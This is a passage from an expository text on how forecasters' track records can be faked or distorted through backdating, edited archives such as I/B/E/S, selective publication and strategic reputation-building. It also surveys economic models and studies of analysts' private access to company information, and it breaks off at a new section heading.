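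A break in accuracy marks the point where the author's information ran out, and forgery is only one possible cause. If the adviser's cousin retires, the adviser's record will have the same break although every date in it is genuine. Some forgeries have no break, because the forger predicted nothing beyond the day he was writing, or planted errors in the early part as a careful insider would. A break is also visible only if the later predictions are definite enough to fail. The motto "Light in the sky", which believers connect to Leo XIII because he had a comet in his coat of arms, is loose enough to fit many popes. René Thibaut and Hildebrand Troll accept that the first 71 mottos are forgeries but think the rest are genuine. Troll notes that the later ones are more symbolic, but a forger who had run out of facts would probably have made them more symbolic too.

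A correctly dated forecast can still appear to have been made in time to use when it wasn't, if the date doesn't include the time. A reader's comment on *Analyst Back Dating Scandal* (Ritholtz, 2007), a blog post about stock analysts, describes how this happens. A company announces bad results at 4:30 p.m., after the market has closed. Analysts quickly change their ratings from "strong buy" to "sell" and date the change that day. The price falls the next day, and anyone who measures returns from the previous close credits the analysts with a warning that no client could have acted on.

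### Edited predictions

Alexander of Abonoteichus ran an oracle in Asia Minor in the second century AD, and some of his predictions failed. The satirist Lucian, a hostile witness, says that Alexander secretly read the questions his clients submitted on sealed scrolls. According to Lucian, he either melted the wax under the seal with a hot needle and closed the scroll again afterwards, or took a mould of the seal so that he could make a new one. Clients got their scrolls back with the seal apparently intact and the god's reply written on the outside.

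Alexander read the scrolls to find out what his clients wanted to know, but he still could not foresee what would happen to them. He often promised sick people a full recovery, and when they died he had another oracle ready to retract the promise. He employed both the writers and the custodians of the oracles, so his own staff kept the record on which his reputation depended.

The same suspicion arose about I/B/E/S, a modern database of stock analysts' recommendations, then owned by the data vendor Thomson Financial. Investors, regulators and academics use it to measure analysts' track records. In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston compared seven copies of the whole database that they had obtained between 2000 and 2007. For each pair of copies, they matched records by broker, stock and date over the years both covered, where the two should have been identical. They counted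 altered ratings, deleted records, added records and records that had lost the analyst's name. The database scores a strong buy as 1 and a strong sell as 5, so a higher average is less optimistic.

| Copies compared | Records in the earlier copy | Records changed | Average rating of changed records, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 and 2001 | 222,694 | 24,116 (10.8%) | 2.28, then 2.41 |
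| 2001 and 2002 | 266,619 | 22,473 (8.4%) | 2.28, then 2.08 |
| 2002 and 2003 | 280,567 | 36,762 (13.1%) | 1.98, then 2.28 |
| 2003 and 2004 | 332,145 | 57,770 (17.4%) | 2.17, then 2.70 |
| 2004 and 2005 | 450,225 | 97,582 (21.7%) | 2.89, then 1.78 |
| 2005 and 2007 | 414,881 | 6,580 (1.6%) | 2.15, then 2.36 |

Early drafts of the research made the changes look like a cover-up. Klein (2006) reported in *Rewriting History?* that the first draft had found evidence of manipulation in nearly 20,000 records. The researchers had to withdraw that draft when Thomson gave them new information, according to WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data*. A February 2007 draft, quoted by Ritholtz, raised the count to 54,729 changes between a 2002 copy of the data and a 2004 copy. Strong buys had disappeared and sells had appeared while regulators were punishing banks for having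 promoted internet stocks. Buying the top-rated stocks and betting against the lowest-rated ones looked 15.9% to 42.4% more profitable on the later copy. Analysts' names had disappeared from recommendations by 85% of the 280 brokers still publishing research, but from none by the 89 brokers that had stopped.

The pattern is less one-sided across the seven copies. The changes made analysts' past recommendations look less optimistic in four of the six comparisons and more optimistic in the other two. The twelve firms that regulators had sanctioned accounted for more than their share of the changed records in the 2000 and 2001 copies, but less than their share in later ones. One would expect the reverse if those firms had been altering their records to look better after the scandal.

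To find out how far each copy was from the truth, Ljungqvist and colleagues used a corrected version from 2007 in which they had also restored brokers' original ratings. Some of the errors had made analysts look worse. After the Nasdaq peak in March 2000, stocks that an analyst had just upgraded earned an average of 0.191% a day according to the corrected records, but 0.159% according to the 2004 copy. (*Forensic Finance* (2008), a review of research on financial misconduct, gives the same two figures the other way round.)

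The errors mattered more directly to anyone choosing an analyst by past results. The researchers ranked analysts every six months by how the stocks they upgraded or downgraded had moved, then measured how far the best fifth outperformed the worst fifth over the next six months. The 2002 copy overstated this gap by 20.5%, and the 2001 and 2004 copies by 15.0% and 7.5%. The gap remained in the corrected records, so past performance still helped predict future performance, but less than it appeared to in most of the earlier copies.

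Thomson's account changed over time. In late 2006 it told the researchers that software glitches had removed the analysts' names, and it changed how it generated the files to prevent this in future. In March 2007 its director of media relations, in a comment under Ritholtz's post, called the researchers' claims "baseless and without merit" and said they had not understood the database. In May the company began telling selected clients, in confidence, that it had inadvertently added, dropped or altered tens of thousands of recommendations. It blamed most additions and deletions on a table that translated each broker's wording into the five-point scale. If a broker changed "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk might overwrite the old entry instead of adding a new one. The system could then no longer read the old wording, so every earlier "market perform" from that broker vanished until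 someone restored the entry. One broker lost all 1,716 of its "market perform" recommendations this way in September 2001. Thomson restored them in November 2002, apparently without telling subscribers.

Most of the altered ratings had a different cause. When brokers simplified their rating scales, some asked Thomson to convert their old recommendations to the new scale, and it did. The edits were deliberate, though understandable, and they left the database with ratings that no client had received at the time.

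*Forensic Finance* concludes that the vendor was probably sloppy rather than trying to remove embarrassing recommendations. The mixed direction of the changes supports this, but doesn't rule out that somebody took advantage of the mess. The researchers could detect the changes only because they had old copies of the database. The same vendor's file of earnings forecasts also changed. Between 2009 and 2015 it lost about 230,000 old forecasts and gained about 118,000, and the later version makes analysts look more accurate and less biased over the same years.

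### Publishing only the successes

A forecaster can also build an impressive record without falsifying anything. Suppose a swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a certain stock will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who got the correct tip, again splitting them in half, and he continues this way each week. After ten rounds and 2,046 letters, one person has received ten correct tips in a row, and the swindler asks that person for money.

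The swindler wrote and postmarked every forecast before its outcome was known, but he knew each result when he chose who would receive the next letter. Among thousands of traders, some will have similar runs of correct forecasts by luck alone.

The last recipient cannot tell from his ten letters alone whether to trust the sender. He also needs to know how many other people got letters and whether they all got the same tips. An honest adviser who is right 80% of the time and writes to a single client will get ten calls in a row right with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If there is one such adviser for every swindler, each adviser produces an average of 0.11 clients who have seen a perfect run, while each swindler always produces one. About nine in ten people who have seen a perfect run are then dealing with a swindler. But if each honest adviser sends the same tips to 1,024 people, he produces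 an average of 110 such clients, and a recipient would be right to trust the run.

The same method works on a Brier score. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about 200 events, half of which will happen, and says 80% or 20% at random. He will be on the right side of 50% about 100 times, and his expected score is 0.34. If he publishes only the 100 successes, his score is 0.04, but a client may be suspicious that events he called 80% likely always happened. If he also publishes 25 failures and hides the other 75, his record is perfectly calibrated and has a score of 0.16, the same as the truthful forecaster's in the rain example.

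An archive can also become selective without dishonesty. Thomson permanently deleted some records from I/B/E/S because the brokers no longer wanted their data there. It notified clients, and there is no evidence that the brokers chose which records to remove by how they had turned out, but the remaining records cover only brokers who were willing to keep their data in the archive.

### Timestamps, hashes and registers

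The simplest protection against backdating is to give each forecast to someone else who records when it arrived. The recorder must have no stake in the forecaster's reputation, which rules out Alexander's custodians. The recorded time must also be precise enough for the question. A date is enough for a forecast of next year's election, but a stock recommendation needs the hour and minute, and whoever measures its performance should start from the first price at which a client could have traded.

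A forecaster who doesn't want to reveal a forecast early can publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone who has the text can compute the string, but with a good hash function nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find a second text that gives the same string.

The forecaster writes down the question, his probability, the date and a long random string. Without the string, anyone who knew his usual wording could hash it with each of the 101 whole-number percentages and see which one matched. He then hashes the text and string together and publishes the hash somewhere he can't alter, such as a newspaper. When the question resolves, he reveals the text and the string so that anyone can hash them. If the result matches the published hash, he must have written the forecast before he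 published the hash, and cannot have changed it since.

Publishing a hash of a prediction before the event prevents backdating and editing, but not selection. There are 1,024 possible sequences of rises and falls over ten weeks, so a dishonest forecaster can write out all of them, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the text that turned out to be right, which will match its hash.

A complete register solves this problem. Each forecast gets the next number in a single public sequence before its question resolves, and each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or insert an entry without changing all the hashes that follow. The forecaster must reveal every entry by a fixed date, and any entry he keeps hidden gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, so hiding a forecast can never improve his score. If the forecaster with 200 random forecasts revealed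 only the 125 that make him look good, his score would be (125 × 0.16 + 75 × 1)/200 = 0.475, compared with 0.34 if he revealed everything.

Each forecaster must also have only one register. A swindler could keep 1,024 registers under different names, each complete and correctly numbered, and show clients the best. Someone therefore has to tie each register to an identifiable person or firm from the start. Live tests of AI systems need the same precaution, because a developer could otherwise enter many versions and report only the best result.

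Forecasting platforms store forecasts themselves and score them by their own rules. Some also discourage people from skipping questions. At Metaculus, for example, a forecaster's share of a tournament's prize money depends on how much they forecast as well as how accurate they were. A user with several accounts could still make different predictions from each and then show only the most accurate account's record.

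### Forecasts entered after the answer is known

Some forecasts arrive after the answer is out but before the platform has closed the question. Platforms can partly address this by scoring forecasts over time instead of scoring only the last one. According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the platform calculates a score for each day a question is open and averages them. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* also describes scores averaged over the lifetime of the question. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, but the answer is in the news after day 90. A forecaster who said 50% until then and 100% afterwards gets an average Brier score of 0.225, not much better than the 0.25 he would have got by staying at 50%. But if the news came after day 10, his score would be 0.025, so averaging helps only if the platform closes the question soon after the answer is out.

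A forecaster who joins a question only after the news has reported the outcome would get a perfect score for every day he took part. He gains less if his score is compared with other users' scores. Good Judgment Open, for example, shows each user the median score for the days on which that user had an active forecast. If most of the others have also updated their forecasts after the news, their scores for those days will be nearly perfect too. He still looks good if many of them have left old forecasts in place.

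Retroactive closing deals with both cases. The platform moves the closing time back to before the answer was available and discards every later forecast, as the obsolete Metaculus draft policy proposed for rocket launches. In the 100-day example, the forecaster gets his 0.25 whether the news came after day 90 or day 10, and the latecomer gets no score. But someone has to decide when the answer became available, which is easy for a launch with a public countdown and harder for a merger that leaks through a week of rumours.

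Retroactive closing can also tempt forecasters to exaggerate, if the platform averages scores in the wrong way. Suppose a question is open for two days. There is a 50% chance that the event happens at the end of the first day, and otherwise it never happens. An honest forecaster says 50% on the first day and, if the question is still open, 0% on the second. If the event happens, the platform closes the question after one day, and the first forecast makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, the first forecast makes up only half. A forecaster who says p on the first day therefore has an expected loss of

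½(1 − p)² + ½ · ½p²,

which is smallest at p = 2/3. He does best by saying 67% when he believes 50%, although the Brier score is strictly proper for a single forecast. The platform can remove the temptation by dividing by the two planned days in both cases. The expected loss then becomes ¼(1 − p)² + ¼p², and he does best by saying 50%.

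## How an adviser with private information builds a reputation and exploits it

An adviser whose record is complete, correctly dated and unedited can still use it to win a client's trust and then profit by giving her bad advice. In economists' models of this strategy, the client doesn't know what the adviser wants and has to judge him by how his past advice turned out.

### Telling the truth until it pays to lie

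In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a client who must decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. The adviser knows the answer to each question. He may be a friend, who wants the client to do well, or an enemy, who gains when she does badly. An enemy can say anything a friend can, so an adviser becomes credible only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. This gives an enemy a reason to tell the truth until he would gain more by using his reputation to mislead her than by keeping it.

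In a simple example, a client faces two decisions, each with two options that seem equally good to her. She will gain or lose 1 on the first decision and 10 on the second. She starts out 60% sure that her adviser is a friend rather than an enemy who gains whatever she loses.

If an enemy lies about the first decision, he gains 1, but the decision maker then knows he is an enemy and ignores him. If he tells the truth, he loses 1 but keeps her trust, then gains 10 by lying about the second decision, for a total of 9. With these beliefs, he does better to tell the truth first whenever the second stake is more than twice the first.

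The client is right to trust him, even though he may be cheating her. She gains 1 on the first decision for certain and an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on the second, compared with nothing if she ignores all advice. But she would do better if enemies were impatient and lied about the first decision. She would gain an average of only 0.2 on that decision, but she would then know whether to trust him on the second, and her average total would be 6.2 instead of 3.

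A more suspicious client is harder for the enemy to exploit. If she is only 30% sure that the adviser is a friend, and all enemies tell the truth at first, she learns nothing from a correct answer and won't follow the second piece of advice. In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, enemies tell the truth about the first decision with probability 3/7 and lie otherwise. A correct answer then raises her belief to 50%, just enough that she sometimes follows the second piece of advice (one time in five, with these stakes).

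Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, worked out how this behaviour changes with reputation in a longer game where the two sides' interests conflict only some of the time. In one example, a health agency knows whether the risk of infection is high. The public wants to take precautions only when the risk is high, but the agency always wants people to take them. The public thinks the agency might be a type that follows a fixed rule and seldom raises false alarms. After each announcement, the public learns the true risk and updates its belief about the agency by Bayes' rule.

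In the equilibrium that is best for the agency, an agency with a very high reputation raises a false alarm whenever the risk is low, and people still believe it. At lower reputations it sometimes lies, and in nearly all the computed cases it tells the truth less often as its reputation improves. The paper suggests, from anecdotal evidence, that Toyota and Volkswagen similarly relaxed their standards at the height of their popularity. In a related model, Pei (2023) finds that a dishonest sender prefers to imitate the types most averse to lying, since people trust them most.

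### How noise protects a liar

In Sobel's model, the adviser knows every answer, so the client finds him out after one lie. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to advisers whose private information is sometimes wrong. Their adviser is an insider in a financial market. He receives a private signal about which of two values an asset will have, makes a public announcement, and trades at the resulting price. The market then learns the value and revises its belief about his honesty. An honest insider always announces his signal, while an opportunist may announce the opposite and trade against the people who believe him.

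Suppose the market gives a 50% chance that the insider is honest. An honest insider's calls are right 80% of the time. An opportunist has equally good information but lies half the time at random, so his calls are right 50% of the time. After one correct call, the market's belief that he is honest is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40/0.65 ≈ 62%.

After one error it is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10/0.35 ≈ 29%.

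The damage from an error depends on how often an honest insider would make one.

| How often the private signal is right | Belief in honesty after a correct call | Belief in honesty after an error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 44% |
| 80% | 62% | 29% |
| 95% | 66% | 9% |
| 100% | 67% | 0% |

With perfect information, one error proves that the insider lied. With noisy information, he can always blame bad luck.

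A lie can also be profitable. Suppose the asset is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. In the 80% case, the market expects an announcement of "good" to be right 65% of the time, so the price goes to 0.65. An opportunist with a bad signal expects the asset to be worth 0.20. If he announces "good" and sells, he expects to make 0.45 per share. If he truthfully announces "bad", the price falls to 0.35 and he expects to make only 0.15 by selling. But once the outcome is known, the market would on average be 55% sure of his honesty if he had told the truth, and only 35% sure if he had lied. Whether he lies therefore depends on how much he cares about future profits and how much a better reputation would add to them.

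Each correct call multiplies the odds that the insider is honest by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each error by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so two correct calls make up for one error. But an opportunist who keeps lying half the time makes about one error for every correct call, and each such pair multiplies the odds by 0.64. After ten calls with five errors, the market's estimate of the probability that he is honest is about 10%, and after twenty calls with ten errors it is about 1%.

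Benabou and Laroque conclude that noise lets opportunists manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out. This is compatible with a 2004 theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, cited by Mathevet and colleagues, that a strategic sender eventually loses his reputation for being trustworthy. The market's belief that he is honest can fall towards zero without any single call proving that he lied. Because truthfulness is hard to verify, Benabou and Laroque argue that regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders, which would stop an insider from earning the 0.45 per share.

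These models assume that some advisers are always honest, but nobody is honest by nature in Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by ‘Small’ Traders*. An insider makes announcements about an asset after trading in it, and the market ignores him in future if his recent announcements moved the price the wrong way. If he puts enough weight on future profits, he moves the price in the right direction whenever he has information. When he has none, he may bluff by buying or selling at random and making a matching announcement. Insiders who seldom have information bluff more readily than those who usually do, so the model predicts more bluffing from people on the edge of a company than from its chief executive.

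### Advisers who only want to look well informed

Many forecasters have no stake in what the client does and only want her to think they are good. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that such forecasters usually won't report honestly, even though they want to be known for accuracy. In the paper's model, an expert receives a private signal, whose quality depends on an ability he doesn't know himself, and sends a report. An evaluator later sees the outcome and judges his ability from the report and the outcome together.

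In the simplest version there are two outcomes and two possible signals. Consider an expert on mergers whose signal is right 70% of the time, averaged over the abilities he might have. The regulator approves 80% of mergers, and his signal about this one points to refusal. By Bayes' rule, the chance of approval is still

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%.

If the evaluator takes reports at face value, a correct report improves the adviser's reputation and a wrong one harms it, so the adviser says that his signal pointed to approval, and the evaluator never learns about the warning sign. In this example, the adviser reports both possible signals honestly only if the prior chance of approval is between 30% and 70%. The paper proves that when signals can take many values, fully honest reporting is impossible in equilibrium except in special cases.

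A proper scoring rule would remove this problem, because the expert could report 63% and be rewarded for it. The problem arises when an evaluator uses the report to infer what the expert saw. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) apply the same idea to numerical forecasts in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, a forecaster's private signal is 4%, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 3%, from which a trusting market would infer that her signal was 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she would look better informed if the market thought her signal had been 3%. She therefore announces 2.5%, which is what an honest forecaster with a 3% signal would announce.

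An evaluator who understands this will stop taking forecasts at face value, and in equilibrium the forecasts are vaguer instead of biased. Other incentives encourage exaggeration instead of caution. In a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins, a bold forecast has fewer rivals near it, so contestants exaggerate what their private information tells them. The paper cites two empirical studies in which forecast errors are more consistent with exaggeration than with caution. Experts who know their own ability may also exaggerate if the evaluator expects them to state their beliefs honestly. To correct for the bias, an evaluator therefore has to know which incentive the forecaster faces.

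Misreporting by real analysts is hard to measure because researchers rarely know what the analysts privately believed. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this problem by controlling the private information in a laboratory experiment. A ball was drawn from one of two equally likely urns. Each ball had a coloured shell and a hidden core, either of which could be blue or orange. The shell always matched the core in the informative urn, while the two colours were unrelated in the uninformative urn. Before seeing the ball's shell, a reporter chose whether to report its colour truthfully or say "blue" regardless. An evaluator then saw the report and the core, and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher.

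Each of the 94 participants played 64 rounds, half with six blue cores in every ten balls and half with eight. With six, a reporter who sees an orange shell should put the chance of a blue core at one in three, so honesty can benefit him if the evaluator trusts him. With eight, the chance is 57%, and he does better to say "blue". The results below are for rounds in which participants already had experience with the mix of balls being used.

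| Blue cores in ten | Can honesty be an equilibrium? | Chose the truthful plan | Chose to say "blue" always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | 49% | 51% |
| 8 | no | 37% | 63% |

Reporters were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but about half chose the dishonest plan even where honesty could have worked. That plan produces a false report only when the shell is orange, so given how often that happens, a little over a fifth of reports would be false in each condition. About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time in both conditions, 30% were mostly truthful in both, and only 15% switched as the theory predicts.

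The evaluators also made mistakes. With eight blue cores, a report of "blue" for an orange core was weak evidence against the reporter, because so many reporters said "blue" regardless. An evaluator who knew this would have put the chance of an informative urn at 44%, but the average estimate was 30%. In a second version, the evaluator was a computer that treated every report as true. With six blue cores, this made the truthful plan about 17 percentage points more common, so the reporters' dishonesty came partly from doubts about whether human evaluators would believe them.

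### Imitating experts, and the timing of predictions

Forecasters can often choose when to speak, and their timing is evidence about their expertise. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, model an analyst who may be an expert or a quack. In each period before an event, an expert may learn the outcome, while a quack never does. Either type can make at most one prediction, and both care about their reputation before and after the event. The paper looks for equilibria in which experts speak as soon as they learn the outcome and otherwise stay silent.

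Quacks must then imitate everything experts do. If only experts made early predictions, for example, any quack could gain a perfect reputation by making one. An expert who already knows the answer must also have a reason not to wait, so a correct early prediction has to earn a better reputation than a correct late one. This is possible only if quacks make up a smaller share of early forecasters than of late ones, which makes late predictions less informative.

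The table gives solutions of the paper's equations for its two-period example. It assumes that experts and quacks are equally common, that an expert who doesn't yet know the answer has a 50% chance of learning it in each period, and that the analyst's payoff is the square of the odds that he is an expert.

| What the analyst does | Belief that he is an expert, before the outcome | After a correct prediction | After a wrong one |
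|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts in period 1 | 49% | 66% | 0% |
| Predicts in period 2 | 47% | 64% | 0% |
| Says nothing | 51% after period 1, 56% after period 2 | | |

Silence improves an adviser's reputation and speaking harms it at first, because quacks are more inclined to speak than experts. A quack will accept that initial harm only if the rewards at the very top are large enough to justify the risk, as they are in a market with a few star analysts. Otherwise, all predictions are made on a single date. Several studies of earnings forecasts have found that earlier forecasts are more informative. Researchers usually explain this by herding, where late forecasters copy early ones, but here the same pattern appears with a single analyst who has nobody to copy.

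### A hiring rule for strategic forecasters

*Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) lets the evaluator set the rules, whereas the evaluators so far have only reacted to what forecasters say. A politician who may run for president at the next election wants to hire a good election forecaster, and she judges a forecaster by his predictions for the current election. He is equally likely to be good or bad. In each period, he receives a private signal about the state of the race, and a good forecaster's signals are right more often. He can report anything he likes. Before he starts, she commits to a rule that determines whether she will hire him, based on his sequence of reports and the election's outcome. He wants the job whether he is good or bad, but she wants to hire him only if he is good.

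If a client could see a forecaster's signals directly, she would judge him on their consistency as well as their accuracy. A good forecaster's signals agree with one another more often than a bad one's, so even a run of signals that all pointed to the wrong winner could be a reason to hire him. But when he reports the signals himself, consistency is no longer evidence of skill, because a bad forecaster can report the same thing every time.

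Under the best hiring rule without random choices, the employer asks the forecaster to predict the winner once, at a well-chosen time, and hires him if and only if he is correct. She ignores everything he says afterwards. This is partly because any sequence of reports that would get him hired whoever won would attract good and bad forecasters alike, so a useful rule has to turn his reports into a bet on one outcome. He then does best to bet on the outcome he thinks more likely, and she only has to decide when he must bet.

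Both types learn more by waiting, but the bad forecaster eventually becomes as accurate as the good one. If a good forecaster's signals are right 80% of the time and a bad one's 60%, and the election always reveals the true state of the race, their chances of a correct prediction are as follows.

| Signals received before predicting | Good forecaster correct | Bad forecaster correct | Difference (percentage points) | Chance that a hired forecaster is good |
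|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 | 57% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 68.3% | 26.0 | 58% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 71.0% | 25.6 | 58% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 78.7% | 20.9 | 56% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 84.6% | 15.3 | 54% |

She should ask after the fifth signal, when the difference is greatest. She learns much less from a correct forecast on the eve of the election. Even the best timing raises the chance of a good hire only from 50% to 58%, because one election is very little evidence. She would learn more from early predictions on many separate questions, but the model doesn't cover that case.

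Deb and colleagues show that the client can achieve the same result without committing to the rule in advance. The result also holds for more than two levels of ability and for information that improves unevenly, as long as the final outcome has only two possible values. If she can make hiring partly random, she can do somewhat better when there are enough periods, but she would struggle to explain such a rule to a rejected candidate.

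### When the adviser has seen the outcome

In Benabou and Laroque's model, the insider's information is noisy, so his lies can pass for honest mistakes. But the noise also makes him wrong one time in five when he tells the truth to build trust. An adviser who can secretly see the outcomes never has to make a mistake. His client still thinks an honest adviser would be right only 80% of the time, so she excuses the errors he makes on purpose.

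A client who starts out 50% sure that her adviser is honest expects an honest adviser to be right 80% of the time and an opportunist half the time. Five correct calls raise her belief in his honesty to 91%. An opportunist whose information was only 80% accurate would get five in a row right 33% of the time if he reported it truthfully, but one who sees the outcomes can always do it. He then lies once, and her belief falls to 81%. Two more correct calls bring it back to 91%, and he can lie again. He can keep lying about every third question indefinitely, and he can choose the questions on which she has most at stake. If he admitted that he knew the answers, he would be in the position of Sobel's adviser and could deceive her only once. Even if he hides it, she could catch him by noticing that his errors fall on the decisions that matter most to her.

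The reputational models assume that the expert doesn't know the outcome when he reports, which is why he leans towards what everyone expects. An expert who can see the outcome no longer has that reason. If the merger expert who hid his warning sign had seen the decision, he would have announced the refusal and gained a reputation for courage as well as accuracy. The ball experiment allows a rough estimate of the benefit. With six blue cores in ten and the estimates that evaluators gave, the truthful plan earned an average rating of about 48 out of 100, and always saying "blue" earned about 47. A reporter who could see the core and was free to name its colour would have averaged 56, whichever urn the ball came from.

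In Smirnov and Starkov's model, the expert learns the outcome itself, never makes a wrong prediction, and earns a reputation for competence. The mathematics would be the same if he learned the outcome from a contact at the regulator. Early predictions earn a higher reward, which puts an adviser who hears each decision the evening before at a disadvantage but favours one who sees internal documents months ahead.

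Deb and colleagues' rule depends on good forecasters having better information than bad ones. An unskilled forecaster who gets access to the outcome before the prediction is due breaks this assumption. Suppose a fifth of the bad forecasters in the election example have such access after five signals. The share of bad forecasters who predict correctly rises from 68% to 75%, and the chance that a hired forecaster is good falls from 58% to 56%. The rule still helps, but it now selects every insider. If insiders get access only after the early deadline, they can't use it in their predictions.

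A client can also reason correctly but consider too few explanations. Suppose an adviser has made ten correct calls in a row. A client who considers only the honest adviser and the opportunist, starting at 50% each, will be 99% sure that he is honest. Another client starts with a 5% suspicion that he sees the outcomes and reports them, and splits the other 95% equally between the first two explanations. After the same ten calls, she thinks it about equally likely that he is honest and that he sees the outcomes. After twenty correct calls, she is 90% sure that he sees them. But she will never learn this from his track record if he imitates an honest adviser by getting one call in five wrong at random.

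## Analysts, brokers and auditors who see company or client data

A record alone may not show whether an adviser relied on skill or access, but researchers can sometimes compare forecasts made before and after the access changed. Suppose an adviser has a cousin who works at a regulator, and the cousin leaves. If the adviser's forecasts then get worse for that regulator's decisions and no others, much of the earlier accuracy on those decisions probably came from the cousin. Economists have used this reasoning to study stock analysts, brokers and fund managers, whose jobs often give them private information about the companies they forecast.

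### How financial firms come to hold private information

A large financial firm may publish forecasts about a company while also selling services to that company, its executives or its shareholders. Each service gives the firm some client data.

| Service | What the firm learns | What this helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Executing trades | who wants to buy or sell, how much and how urgently | price movements, and sometimes the company's results |
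| Lending | the borrower's recent accounts, and any request to relax the terms of a loan | default or poor earnings |
| Auditing | financial results before the company publishes them | whether earnings will beat expectations |
| Meeting managers for research | managers' answers and their tone | earnings and possible deals |

These kinds of access differ greatly in how much they reveal. An auditor who has seen the quarter's earnings already knows almost for certain whether they beat the analysts' average forecast, so the extraction weight could be close to 1. An analyst who notices that a finance director sounds tired may learn very little from it.

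Financial firms usually put barriers between staff who handle client data and those who make forecasts, but clients can't see whether the barriers work. Some access is openly known, and a client who hires an analyst for his regular meetings with managers isn't misled when those meetings improve his forecasts.

### School ties before and after Regulation FD

Before 2000, managers of US companies could tell a favoured analyst about a bad quarter before they told the public. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), which requires a company that gives analysts or investors important non-public information to give it to everyone else too. The rule created a natural experiment by removing one kind of access from all analysts at about the same time.

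In *Sell-Side School Ties*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010) studied sell-side analysts, who work for brokers and publish recommendations for investors. They collected the educational backgrounds of analysts and company officers, then compared the returns on recommendations where the analyst had gone to the same university as a senior officer of the company with the returns on those where the analyst had not. The table gives the difference in annual returns, alongside the figures from an earlier version of the paper (Cohen and colleagues, 2008).

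| Period | 2008 version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 5.40% | up to 6.60% |
| Before Regulation FD | 8.16% | 9.36% |
| After Regulation FD | nearly zero | nearly zero |

The size of the advantage differs between the two versions, but in both it almost disappears after the rule. An investor who looked only at the average for the whole period would have seen a substantial premium for well-connected analysts and might have paid for their advice years after the premium had gone.

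Talent probably doesn't explain most of the premium. Better analysts may attract better access, and a school tie could be a sign of talent, since the universities that produce many chief executives may also produce talented analysts. But the SEC's rule change didn't affect the analysts' talent, so if talent had produced the premium, most of it should have survived.

The date of the rule is a more serious problem, because the internet boom ended that year and recommendations of all kinds began to perform differently. Cohen and colleagues therefore also looked at the United Kingdom, which did not change its rules on selective disclosure, and found that the premium there remained large and statistically significant over the whole period. A worldwide change in stock markets would probably have affected the British premium too.

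The British comparison can't rule out other changes that affected only the United States. In 2003, for example, regulators made ten large brokerage firms separate their research from their investment banking. This could have changed what connected analysts wrote, although it isn't obvious why it would remove an advantage confined to companies run by fellow alumni. I put most weight on private disclosure, as Cohen and colleagues do, but the experiment doesn't show that connected analysts lacked skill. Some may have been good at asking the right questions, an ability the rule also made less useful.

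### What analysts may give in return

Managers choose which analysts they talk to and can decide who asks the first questions on an earnings call. Both sides can benefit from a good relationship. Bradley, Gokkaya and Liu (2019) found in *Ties That Bind* that brokers earned more trading commissions on stocks covered by analysts with professional connections to the company. The companies gained research coverage and invitations to conferences that the brokers hosted for investors.

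An analyst may also publish a forecast that managers will like in order to gain access to them. A small model shows why this can be worthwhile even for an analyst who cares only about accuracy, and why the bias may change over a career. Suppose an analyst without access makes unbiased forecasts with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 cents a share. Private talks with managers would reduce this to 6 cents. But managers talk only to analysts whose previous forecast was flattering, and to flatter them she must add 5 cents to her honest estimate.

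With access and flattery together, her average squared error is 6² + 5² = 61, so her typical error is 7.8 cents, compared with 10 cents for an honest analyst without access. She flatters managers from the start, before she has access, and stops in her last forecast because she won't need their help again.

| Stage of career | Has access? | Deliberate bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | no | +5 cents | 11.2 cents |
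| Middle years | yes | +5 cents | 7.8 cents |
| Last forecast | yes | none | 6.0 cents |
| Honest analyst, never has access | no | none | 10.0 cents |

Her record in the middle years is more accurate than the honest analyst's, although every forecast in it is dishonest. A client who notices the bias can subtract 5 cents from her forecasts and reduce the typical error to 6 cents. But if he does the same with her last forecast, which is honest, his correction brings the typical error back to 7.8 cents. This is a milder version of the case in which an adviser tells the truth to build a reputation and then exploits it, because the analyst distorts her forecasts early and becomes honest at the end.

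The model assumes that managers want high forecasts. Managers who would rather beat a low forecast on the day of the announcement would reward pessimism instead, and an analyst might have to raise her forecasts at some times of the year and lower them at others to please them. In either case, a rule that ends private talks with managers also removes the reason to flatter them. If an analyst's bias and accuracy both fall after such a rule, an evaluator has some evidence that she had been biasing her forecasts to get information that made them more accurate.

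### The broker who takes an executive's order

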